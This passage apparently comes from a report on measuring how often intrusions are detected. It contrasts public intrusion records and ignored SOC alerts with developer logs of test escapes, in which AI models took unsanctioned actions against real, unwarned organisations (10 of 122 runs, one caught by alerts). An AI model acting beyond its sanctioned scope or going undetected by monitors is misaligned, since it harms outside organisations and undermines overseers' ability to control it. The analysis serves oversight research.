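These cases cannot be used to estimate a detection rate, because an intrusion enters the public record only after somebody notices it. If ten intrusions are known, defenders may have caught all ten that occurred, or 1% of a thousand. Mittelsteadt and colleagues likewise conclude that policymakers lack the empirical evidence to judge the size of the threat.

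Known cases are also likely to differ from unknown ones, because noisy attackers are easier to find than quiet ones and a developer can find only those attackers who use its own models. The average delay before detection looks shorter than it really is, since an intruder who has gone undiscovered for a year isn't counted.

A SOC can create the same gap in its own records. If nobody investigates low-severity alerts, the threats among them never surface and nobody corrects the rules that missed them, according to an article in The Hacker News (2026) that draws on Intezer's data. Expert Insights' *Security Teams Ignore Nearly A Third Of Alerts* (2026) describes a survey of 250 security professionals by the vendor Prophet Security. Their teams left an average of 28% of alerts uninvestigated, and 60% of respondents said that such an alert had later turned out to involve a serious incident, which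 covers only incidents discovered some other way.

The test escapes avoid part of this problem. A developer or evaluator has logs of what its models did, including in runs that set off no alarm. AISI could therefore count 10 runs with unsanctioned actions out of 122, when it would have found only one by relying on alerts. The targets were real organisations that had no warning, and their employees and security products were working normally.

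These logs could provide a detection rate, which public reports of intrusions cannot, because the count would include organisations that noticed nothing. Developers would have to list every outside organisation that their models reached, then ask each one whether it had noticed before being told, and if so, when. The rate would apply to models trying to solve tests rather than to spies trying to stay hidden, and a search of the logs might miss some actions.
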